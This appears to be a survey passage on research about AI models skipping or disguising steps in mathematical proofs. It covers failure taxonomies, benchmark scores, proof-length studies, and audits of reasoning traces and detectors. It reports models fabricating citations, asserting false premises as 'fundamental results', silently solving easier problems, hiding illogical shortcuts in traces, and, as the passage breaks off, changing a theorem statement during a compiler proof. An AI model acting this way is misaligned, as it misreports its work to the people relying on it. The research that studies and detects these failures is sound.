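A separate study gives a name to unsupported claims of this kind. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, read the first-batch authors' comments on failed AI answers and sorted the failures into four kinds:

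- Citation fabrication: the model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution. On an algebraic topology question, models cited lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist.
- Premise smuggling: the model asserts a non-trivial claim without proof or citation, usually in words that make it sound like background knowledge.
- Silent reformulation: the model solves an easier problem and presents it as the original. One question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution but ruled out processes defined in terms of that distribution. A model used the Metropolis–Hastings method, which does exactly that.
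- Local-to-global gap: each local step is correct, but the model never checks that the steps fit together. On a geometry question, a model smoothed a surface near each corner without showing that the separate smoothings were compatible.

The main example of premise smuggling comes from the first question of the February batch, which Martin Hairer contributed. It concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over very irregular fields on a three-dimensional torus. The question is whether adding the same smooth, nonzero function ψ to every field produces an equivalent distribution, meaning one that gives probability zero to the same events. The answer is no, because the two distributions are mutually singular, which means that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

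Models reached the wrong answer by comparing the Φ⁴₃ measure, μ, with the Gaussian free field, μ₀, a simpler distribution without the interaction that makes μ difficult. The Cameron–Martin theorem says that shifting a Gaussian measure by a sufficiently regular function gives an equivalent measure, and smooth functions are regular enough in this case. If μ and μ₀ were equivalent, then, with ~ for equivalence, the answer would follow from a short chain:

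μ ~ μ₀ ~ shifted μ₀ ~ shifted μ.

The second link is the Cameron–Martin theorem, and the third follows from the first by applying the same shift to both sides. But the first link is false in three dimensions. The corresponding statement in two dimensions is true, which may be why the false one sounds plausible. In one of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated, the model stated the false link without a citation or derivation and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The question tests whether such a comparison works, so the model assumed the hard part and correctly deduced the rest.

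The same proof also used "well-known" for the fact that smooth functions belong to the class the Cameron–Martin theorem requires. That fact is elementary, and a specialist would accept the label. The two phrases sound equally confident, so a reader has to know the subject to tell which one hides a gap.

### An audit of eight proofs

To see how often this happens, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs: three each for Hairer's question and the algebraic topology question, and two for a question in representation theory. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and a manual check found that each depended on at least one smuggled premise. An automatic check extracted 22 citations and matched 16 to real works. The researchers could not confirm that any of the other six was fabricated.

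They also built a detector for smuggled premises. It searches a proof for phrases such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "clearly" and "trivially", then gives each sentence it finds, with 300 characters of context, to a second language model. This model decides whether the sentence makes a non-trivial claim that the argument depends on and that has neither a proof nor a citation. The search found six sentences. The second model confirmed five, and a software fault prevented it from judging the sixth, the harmless "well-known" fact about smooth functions.

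The five confirmed sentences came from four of the eight proofs, so the detector missed the other four. The premises it missed contained no telltale phrase. In one proof about representation theory, the model applied a real theorem as if an extra twist in the formula made no difference, although the question was about that twist. A checker can catch this only by comparing the theorem's hypotheses with the situation in the proof. A list of suspicious phrases would also have missed the misquoted theorem in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June solution.

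All five confirmed flags were correct, but every proof in the sample contained a smuggled premise, so the study can't show how often the detector would flag a sound proof. It might wrongly flag text like ProofCouncil's passing solution to the combinatorics problem, which uses "standard" results from recent papers.

The finding that all eight proofs contained a smuggled premise needs similar caution. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose the three questions because the first-batch authors' comments had already linked them to fabricated citations or smuggled premises. Only one reader checked the proofs manually. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and weaker than the models in the June test, so the figure is not an estimate of how often current systems make this error.

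Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use the audit to argue against relying on retrieval, in which a model looks up real papers while it writes. Retrieval might prevent invented citations, but it does not prevent false claims that have no citation. Among the solutions covered by the June reports, checking sources would have exposed the invented theorem in the metric geometry solution and the missing lemmas in the probability solutions. But it would have been less useful for the von Neumann algebra solution, where the citation did not show how to apply the result.

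### The October batch

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees again worked blind, but they now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a system was better off submitting nothing than a wrong proof. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, had solved nine for $1,888, which is an extra $926 for each of the two more problems it solved. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

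*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of the other three systems. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems. Siege, a set of instructions and tools that Anthropic built for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five, for which it scored zero. Only two of its answers did not count as correct, and it showed much more restraint than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June. Negative scoring gave developers a reason to build systems that abstain, though the results do not show how much of the change it caused. Humanize, which used the openly downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its solutions contained major errors.

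The writing improved less. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They found the exposition generally weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Several of the June proofs were correct but badly written.

Like the olympiad marks, these scores don't show whether the incorrect solutions still glossed over the hardest step. But GPT-6 Astra failed three of the ten problems, so unsupported claims can have caused at most three failures, whereas they appeared in all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures in June. The comparison is approximate because the problems were different and a score of 0.5 may allow for a repairable gap.

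*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also reports a later run in which GPT-6 Astra, using another harness, solved nine of the October problems. A second language model compared the stated results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. The run is therefore good evidence that the system reached the right conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the proofs skipped steps.

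### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, a week before First Proof announced its October results, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than any panel of this size could referee. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

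OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after their release, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. These counts are small, but readers had had only four days, so the counts don't establish an error rate. First Proof used thirty referees for 39 solutions, and at that ratio 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. The withdrawals are also weak evidence about steps the model left out, because a sign error is a mistake in a written step.

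A computer can rule out such omissions for a large minority of the results. Leech and colleagues report that 42% have a complete Lean proof, and the Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), counted checkable code for about 45% of the papers. A complete Lean proof has no gap as a proof of its formal statement, but human readers must still check the other manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

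A formal proof can prove the wrong statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) describes the same problem at Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems. Media coverage on December 1 reported 2,616 solved problems, but thousands of the site's machine-accepted submissions still needed further review, and reviewers had already classified many of them as answers to the wrong question. This resembles Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's silent reformulation, except that every inference in the substitute proof is valid.

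A complete formal proof may also leave human readers without a complete explanation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) distinguishes five questions that journals implicitly expect referees to answer, including whether the proof is correct and whether its exposition is adequate. A proof assistant settles only one of the five and part of another. For the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had agreed on the formal statement in public beforehand, so there was little doubt about what the proof established. But the first readable guides reduced its central inequality to a list of hypotheses they did not prove, so the formal proof was complete before people had a complete version to read.

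## Comparing the length of model proofs with reference proofs

If models leave out hard steps, their proofs might be shorter than human ones. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's proof with a reference proof, which is a human-written or otherwise accepted proof of the same theorem. They usually do this in a proof assistant, where software can check that the proof is valid and count its lines or tokens (the small units the software splits code into).

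In most of these comparisons, the model's proof is longer than the reference proof of the same theorem. The impression that model proofs are far too short comes largely from comparing averages over different sets of theorems. Comparisons between accepted proofs also can't reveal skipped steps, because a proof the checker accepts has no gaps, however short it is. Evidence about skipped steps has to come from rejected proofs or from proofs in prose.

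### Averages over different theorems

In *RLMEval*, Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025) tested five models on 613 main theorems from six Lean projects that formalize research-level mathematics, leaving out the small supporting lemmas. To compare proof lengths, they gave each model a formal statement and a human proof in prose, and allowed it 128 attempts to write a proof that Lean accepted.

The human-written Lean proofs averaged 16.6 lines. Successful proofs averaged 2.5 to 2.8 lines for four of the models and 6.0 lines for the fifth, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Judging by these averages alone, the models' proofs seem too short, at about a seventh to a third of the length of the human-written ones.

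But the average length of the human proofs covers every theorem, while a model's average covers only the theorems it proved, and the best model proved just 10.3%. Poiroux and colleagues inspected the successful proofs and found that virtually all were longer than the human proofs of the same theorems. The human proofs of these theorems must therefore have been very short, often only a line or two.

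An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that half the theorems in a set need 3 lines and the other half need 30. The reference proofs average

(3 + 30)/2 = 16.5 lines.

A prover that solves only the easy half, in 3 lines each, averages 3 lines without shortening any proof. If it takes 4 lines where 3 would do, each proof is a third longer than necessary, but its average is still less than a quarter of the reference average.

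This selection effect can also distort comparisons between provers. Suppose a better prover solves the easy half and a tenth of the hard half, always in as few lines as the reference. Out of 100 theorems, it proves 50 easy ones and 5 hard ones, and its average is

(50·3 + 5·30)/55 ≈ 5.5 lines.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B looks almost twice as wordy as the first prover, but it writes in the same style and proves more theorems. It was the most successful model in the study and had the longest proofs, so some of its 6.0-line average may come from harder theorems. Some of the length is verbosity, though, because its proofs tended to contain repetitive or redundant steps, and the longest ran to 111 lines.

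The results for individual projects fit this explanation. The best success rate was 32.1% in a project on Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, where the main human proofs averaged 8.8 lines, and 2.7% in the project on Carleson's theorem in analysis, where they averaged 27.0 lines.

### Earlier results by reference length

The selection effect also appeared before today's language models. *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) describes a neural prover for Coq that solved 35% of the theorems whose original proofs had at most ten commands, but only about 3% of those with longer proofs. Among the theorems it solved, the longest original proof had 256 commands when written out in full, and the prover's own proof of that theorem was slightly longer, at 267.

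A dataset of olympiad lemmas shows an even sharper drop. Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, wrote Lean proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems and broke 13 of them into 1,329 lemmas. They then tested several early provers and sorted the results by the length of the reference proof:

| Lines in reference proof | Lemmas | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Goedel-Prover | o3-mini |
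|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 497 | 84.3% | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| 3–5 | 204 | 42.6% | 46.1% | 24.0% |
| 6–10 | 169 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| 11–15 | 103 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 16–25 | 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 26–100 | 210 | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 101–298 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover proved none of the 459 lemmas whose reference proofs were longer than ten lines. Lemmas with reference proofs of one or two lines made up 37% of the dataset but about 80% of DeepSeek-Prover's successes. Its correct proofs averaged fewer than three lines, mainly because the lemmas it solved needed so few.

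The general-purpose model o3-mini proved fewer lemmas in total, but its correct proofs averaged 7.6 lines and the longest had 34. It was also the only model to prove any of the lemmas with longer reference proofs, which partly explains its higher average. The published lengths also understate how long the two specialized provers' proofs were, because Yousefzadeh and colleagues did not count irrelevant lines in proofs they called "bloated".

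These results are out of date, since later systems have produced verified proofs thousands of lines long. They also don't show that length itself caused the failures. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), a pilot study of 100 Coq theorems, found a pattern consistent with theorems with shorter reference proofs being easier to prove, but cautions that length is only an indirect measure of difficulty. A theorem may have a long reference proof because it needs a difficult idea, or because it has many routine cases.

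### Model and reference proofs of the same theorem

A fairer test divides the length of each model proof by the length of the reference proof of the same theorem. Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) did this in *TheoremBench* for a set of Lean tasks built from nearly a hundred classical theorems and their supporting lemmas. They gave four provers up to 64 attempts per task and removed comments and explanatory prose before counting tokens. Among the theorems each prover solved, the median ratio was about 16 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 7.8 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 3.6 for Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and 1.44 for an older version of Goedel-Prover.

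Pham and colleagues attribute the older model's low ratio to the smaller and more selective set of tasks it proved, about 11% compared with 46% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The ratio therefore does not show that the older model writes the most concise proofs. Comparing proofs of the same theorem removes the selection effect between a model and its reference, but not between two models that solved different theorems.

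The ratio can also be large because the reference proof is very short. If the reference proof has five tokens, a ratio of 16 means a model proof of 80 tokens, which is only a few lines. This may matter here because the provers succeeded mostly on easy supporting lemmas. Even so, Pham and colleagues conclude that the models often reached a proof through long, inefficient sequences of tactics instead of a compact plan.

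Human proofs may also be shorter because they could cite lemmas that the models didn't have. In the RLMEval test, models could not see their projects' supporting lemmas and sometimes had to prove equivalent facts themselves, while a human proof could cite the lemma in one line. Citing a lemma can shorten a proof without removing any reasoning, because the reasoning is in the lemma's own proof. TheoremBench mostly avoids this problem by giving the model the earlier results that the reference proof uses, and the model proofs were still longer.

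Software verification gives a similar result. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests models on writing proofs about Rust programs. On 688 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, the model added a median of 24 lines of proof, while human experts had added 9. The human proof was very rarely longer than the model's.

*Lean Census* (2026) compares whole libraries of Lean code. Median proof length ranged from 22 to 49 tokens across the AI-generated libraries and from 10 to 17 across the human-written ones. The AI-generated proofs also stated more intermediate facts, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64. The libraries contain different theorems, so these figures are weaker evidence of verbosity than the comparisons on matched tasks, but they are still evidence against the idea that models generally write fewer intermediate steps than people.

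Model proofs are sometimes about as long as the reference proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a prover on the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel. For the 341 theorems the prover proved, its proofs used an average of 6.018 methods, and the human originals used 6.123. These counts include the lemmas and definitions that a proof cites. About 94% of the generated proofs differed from the originals, so copying doesn't explain the similar lengths.

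Some model proofs are shorter than human ones and still complete. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than those in mathlib, Lean's main library. A reference proof is only one valid proof of a theorem and may not be the shortest.

The software around a model also affects proof length. In *DreamProver* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex's proofs on one set of number theory problems averaged 12.8 in length when the model worked alone and 67.3 when it worked inside a harness called Hilbert. Part of this increase could be another selection effect, if the harness solved harder problems. Neither figure should be treated as the model's natural proof length.

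### How much of a verified proof is unnecessary

Experiments strongly support the opposite complaint, that model proofs are too long. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten Lean proofs. Their system first removes commands that have no effect, then generates many shorter candidates, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and repeats the process on that version. Because Lean checks every candidate, the system cannot shorten a proof by leaving a gap.

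Proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 were shortened by an average of 87% per proof on miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems, and 57% on PutnamBench, which is based on the Putnam university competition. One PutnamBench proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

The mean length of the PutnamBench proofs fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, a reduction of only 45%. This is lower than 57% because the longest proofs, which contributed more to the mean, shrank proportionally less. The 57% figure better describes the typical proof, while the 45% figure describes the change in the total amount of text.

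Long proofs by stronger systems also contained a lot of removable text. Seed-Prover, a system from ByteDance, proved Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, and the proof had about 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. Gu and colleagues shortened this proof by 44% and three other Seed-Prover proofs from the same contest by 50% to 54%. They argue that such provers write bloated proofs because their training rewards only correctness.

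Repairing a failed proof can make it longer. When a shortened miniF2F proof failed, Gu and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2-32B the proof and Lean's error messages. The model repaired 62% of these failures, but even after automatic removal of useless commands, only 4.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best version already found. Most were longer than the original proofs.

A shorter proof can require more work from the computer. Most of the shortened proofs ran faster, but some ran much slower because a single command that tried every case had replaced a longer, more efficient method.

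Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...*, give an extreme example of how much a tactic can hide. A problem from the 1984 AIME defines a function f on the integers by

f(n) = n − 3 when n is at least 1000, and
f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) when n is less than 1000.

The task is to prove that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 worked through the values one at a time, starting from f(1004) = 1001, in a proof of more than 2,000 lines. Xin and colleagues' prover used a single simplification command with the two rules above. Lean accepted both proofs.

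### Lengths of correct and failed proofs

Accepted proofs have no gaps, so failed attempts are a better place to look for a link between length and omission. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) compared the two in a setting with almost no automation. The models had to prove statements of elementary logic using only three axioms and one rule of inference, which is close to Hilbert's standard. They had no tactics that could compress many steps into one.

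Most of the solved problems had a correct proof of fewer than 30 lines. For most models, correct proofs were shorter on average than the model's proofs overall, but for six strong models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, they were longer. Some models wrote extremely long failed proofs, the longest being 2,045 lines by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that some models may keep writing when they cannot solve a problem.

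That failed proof is about as long as DeepSeek-Prover-V2's valid calculation of f(84). Correct proofs can differ greatly in length even when they prove the same short statement. Several models proved "if not A, then A implies B" in 25 steps, while GPT-5.1 took 89.

Averages over all of a model's attempts mix easy and hard problems, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared correct and failed proofs on the same problems. They selected problems that at least three models solved and at least three failed, and divided the length of each proof by the length of the shortest correct proof any model found. A ratio below 1 means an attempt was shorter than every known correct proof.

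The average ratio for failed proofs was below 1 for 11 of the 16 models. GPT-5.1's failed proofs averaged 0.59 and its correct ones 1.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, averaging 3.41 for failed proofs and 1.19 for correct ones. Failed proofs were often too short, as the simple claim predicts, but a few models' failed proofs were much longer.

The ratios do not distinguish between the ways a short proof can fail. It may omit a hard step, apply the rule incorrectly, or reach the wrong conclusion. It may also present a formula as an instance of an axiom when it is not, which is the closest formal equivalent of calling a claim "standard".

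Difficulty also depends on more than size. On another task in the same benchmark, the best models did very well on some problem types with large statements and much worse on smaller problems that required recovering a hidden counting argument. Every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems of one such type.

The reference proofs in *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) vary more in length, from 9 to 1,012 lines. Each of the 200 tasks has two programs that compute the same sequence of integers, one found by automated search and the other written by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The task is to prove in Lean that the two programs give the same output for every input.

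Six models tried the tasks without feedback from Lean, and none proved more than three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none. Together the models proved eight tasks, which is too few to estimate a success rate for each length of reference proof. But all eight were among the 21 of the 200 tasks that a one-line script of standard tactics can prove.

Reference length is misleading even on these 21 tasks. The shortest reference proof in the benchmark has nine lines, so each of these tasks has a reference proof at least nine times as long as necessary. The models still failed on 13 of them. Lin and Chen suggest that the models probably struggled to understand the programs, since the proofs were easy once one knew which tactics to choose.

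The length of the final proof is also a poor guide to how much reasoning went into it. The three general-purpose models wrote medians of 36,700 to 71,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and still failed most of these 21 tasks. All six models are openly downloadable and had no chance to correct errors, so the scores do not represent the best current systems.

### What length can reveal about omission

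The length of an attempted proof can show that something is missing only when the length of the shortest possible proof is known. In a system with fixed axioms and rules, any attempt shorter than that minimum must contain an invalid step or fail to reach the conclusion. But the minimum is rarely known, and the shortest proof that a group of models found is only an upper limit on it.

The minimum length also depends on how much one step may do. In another of their tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou let models write any step that followed logically from earlier statements, and a program checked each step. OpenAI models then tried to derive the goal from all the premises in one step. Such a proof has no gap, but it is a shortcut. The researchers ruled this out by letting each step cite at most five statements.

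Reference proofs can mislead in the same way. In one example from that task, an automatic theorem prover found a proof with 16 lemmas, while GPT-5 and three other models found a complete proof in eight steps. A rule that rejected any proof less than half as long as the reference would come close to rejecting the models' proof, which is the better one.

Prose proofs have no fixed rules of inference, so researchers must judge which words the argument needs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, count conciseness among their measures of proof quality, though they accept that a beginner may want more detail than an expert. They ask a language model to shorten a proof as far as possible without changing its argument, then calculate

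C = words in the original / words in the shortened version.

A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has C = 3.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wordiest model tested, had this value on average. Unlike a comparison with a human proof, this measure does not penalize a model for choosing a method that takes more steps.

Concise models were not generally less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was the second most concise model and the most accurate, with correct and complete solutions to 93.4% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's usual brevity is therefore a poor reason to suspect that it skips steps.

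Petrov and colleagues reran the benchmark with two prompts that asked for shorter proofs. The median drop in accuracy was 5.5 percentage points with the milder prompt and 10.9 with the stronger one, and the worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. The shortened solutions sometimes skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof. This is the most direct evidence here that pressure to write less can cause models to omit steps, though the olympiad prompts had asked for every step.

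Conciseness scores are also unreliable when nobody checks that the proofs are complete. Petrov and colleagues normally compare only proofs that pass a check for correctness and completeness. When they included all solutions, Step-3.5-Flash gained 303 rating points for conciseness, because its wrong solutions were often high-level arguments with little detail. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 375 points. They found similar trends when they required only a correct final answer and allowed incomplete justifications.

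Checking each inference in a proof can reveal omissions that the proof's length does not. Some researchers had reported that GPT-4 could write a correct prose proof of a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. When Yousefzadeh and colleagues wrote a formal proof of the same problem, they found that GPT-4's proof lacked a crucial step.

The proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k+3 would be just as hard to judge by length. If a writer deleted its one-line lemma and added three lines about why N is odd, the incomplete proof would be longer than the complete one.

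## Audits of reasoning traces and working sessions

A finished proof can show that a step is missing, but not how the model came to leave it out. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, also leave a log of the whole working session. An auditor can check a trace or log step by step for the point where the model stopped reasoning and asserted the result.

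Some audits withhold the correct answer from the auditor, since knowing that an answer is right can make a weak argument look better. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), for example, the auditor sees one trace at a time, rates it as supported, refuted or uncertain, and identifies the first invalid step in any trace it refutes.

### Illogical steps in correct Putnam solutions

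*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts" in solutions to Putnam problems, where a model uses clearly illogical reasoning to jump to a correct but unjustified conclusion and never acknowledges this in the trace. A step counts only if the model also classifies it as illogical when asked in a separate chat.

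One problem from 2024 asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but the trace contains no such examination.

The one failed example does not support any step of the missing argument, which takes only a few lines. If n is at least 3, the equation forces b, then a, then c to be even, so halving all three gives a smaller solution. If n = 2, remainders on division by 3 show that a and c, and then b, are multiples of 3, so dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution. Positive integers cannot decrease forever, so no solution exists.

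In another solution with a correct final answer, the same model gave the infinite sum 2 + 4 + 8 + ... the value −2. With extended thinking on, it argued that a determinant was nonzero partly because it had to be a perfect square, although zero is also a perfect square.

To find such steps, Arcuschin and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the correct answer, on the 215 of 326 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A model then marked the steps that the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, answered eight yes/no questions about individual steps, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, whether it made the final answer easier to reach, and whether it was ever retracted or acknowledged in the trace. One of the researchers reviewed every response that fitted the pattern.

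They tested three pairs of models. One model in each pair was a "thinking" model, which writes a long trace before its answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Confirmed to contain a shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
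| QwQ 32B Preview, thinking | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The published rates for the last two models, 8.7% (10/115) and 2.4% (1/41), seem to have swapped denominators. Some of the paper's counts also list 51 correct answers for Qwen 72B, which would make its rate 19.6%. In every pair, the thinking model had the lower rate, though the counts are small.

Requiring a correct answer helps separate shortcuts from plain mistakes, but it also excludes many shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make two new attempts at each of the 13 problems on which it had taken a confirmed shortcut. Of the 26 attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the correct answer. Of the 9 attempts without a shortcut, 8 were correct.

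Arcuschin and colleagues later reran the audit on the same traces with a 2026 judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but high agreement is expected when nearly all steps are sound. The new judge flagged many more responses, including 24 of the 69 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, though these counts do not appear to include the manual review that reduced the original ones. Thinking models still had lower rates of flagged responses than non-thinking models.

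### Asking a model about its own steps

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in separate chats, it called at least one step clearly illogical in all 13 that had a confirmed shortcut. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model could recognize its shortcuts, because it also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 solutions.

The counts for individual steps are more informative. The model flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcut steps, or 81%, but only about 7% of the other steps. DeepSeek-R1 flagged all three of its confirmed steps and fewer than 4% of the rest. The weaker models did much worse. Qwen 72B flagged 3 of 14, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged none of 4.

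The method produces some of this agreement for Claude, because a step could count as a confirmed shortcut only if the thinking version of the same model had already flagged it.

### Shortcuts by models from 2026

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, come closest to repeating this work on 2026 models, though they use a broader definition and a different judge. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from olympiad-level sources and the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark. They looked for correct answers in which the model had replaced an essential step with a guess, a search or an unsupported assertion.

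Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut covers some solutions that have no logical gap. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the sixth root as about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. They call this a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but the match proves the answer if the calculations are right, since a whole number has only one factorization into primes.

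Other cases leave a real gap in the proof. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23²·1867. A human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, while an early version of the automatic judge accepted the claim.

The final judge was a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. It was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model voted on its own solutions. To calibrate the judge, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and found shortcuts in 35.2%. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 75.4% of the time, only modestly better than the 65% it would have scored by calling every solution sound. It missed 39% of the solutions in which the experts found shortcuts and flagged 17% of those they considered sound.

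Ren and colleagues conclude that their shortcut rates are lower bounds, but this depends on how common shortcuts are. If p is the true rate and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge flags

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

of the solutions, which is more than p whenever p is below about 30%. In ordinary use, the judge probably raises fewer false alarms, because the calibration sample contained extra suspicious solutions. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. Even so, the lowest rates could be too high.

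| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
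| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more that were both correct and free of shortcuts. Newer models usually took fewer shortcuts than older ones from the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, with shortcuts in 38.2% of its solutions, right or wrong, compared with 20.9% for Opus 4.7.

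Ren and colleagues then told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to report that they could not solve a problem rigorously. They warn that without this option, a model may hide a shortcut instead of reporting failure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the same reason for letting models abstain.

Under the strictest of four prompts, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, while the share that were correct without shortcuts fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. Most of the lost accuracy in mathematics therefore came from solutions that the judge considered to contain shortcuts.

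Prompting models to show why the answer was necessary or unique raised the share of correct answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2% on competition mathematics. This suggests the models could have supplied some of the derivations they skipped. But the prompts and the judge draw on the same expert labels, so some solutions may only have looked more like derivations to the judge.

Checking for wrong steps is a poor substitute for this kind of audit. Among correct solutions, a step checker passed 14.7% of those that used shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of those that did not. A numerical search can carry out every calculation correctly and still skip the derivation the problem requires.

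### A compiler proof written over five days

A model can't hide a gap in a proof when a proof assistant checks every inference, but it can change the statement it is proving. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this during a long project using the coding agent Claude Code.

The project concerned CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. One stage of the compiler rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. The agent had to adapt a human-written proof for a related stage to prove that this one preserves the program's behaviour. It wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours, with 114 prompts from Paraskevopoulou.

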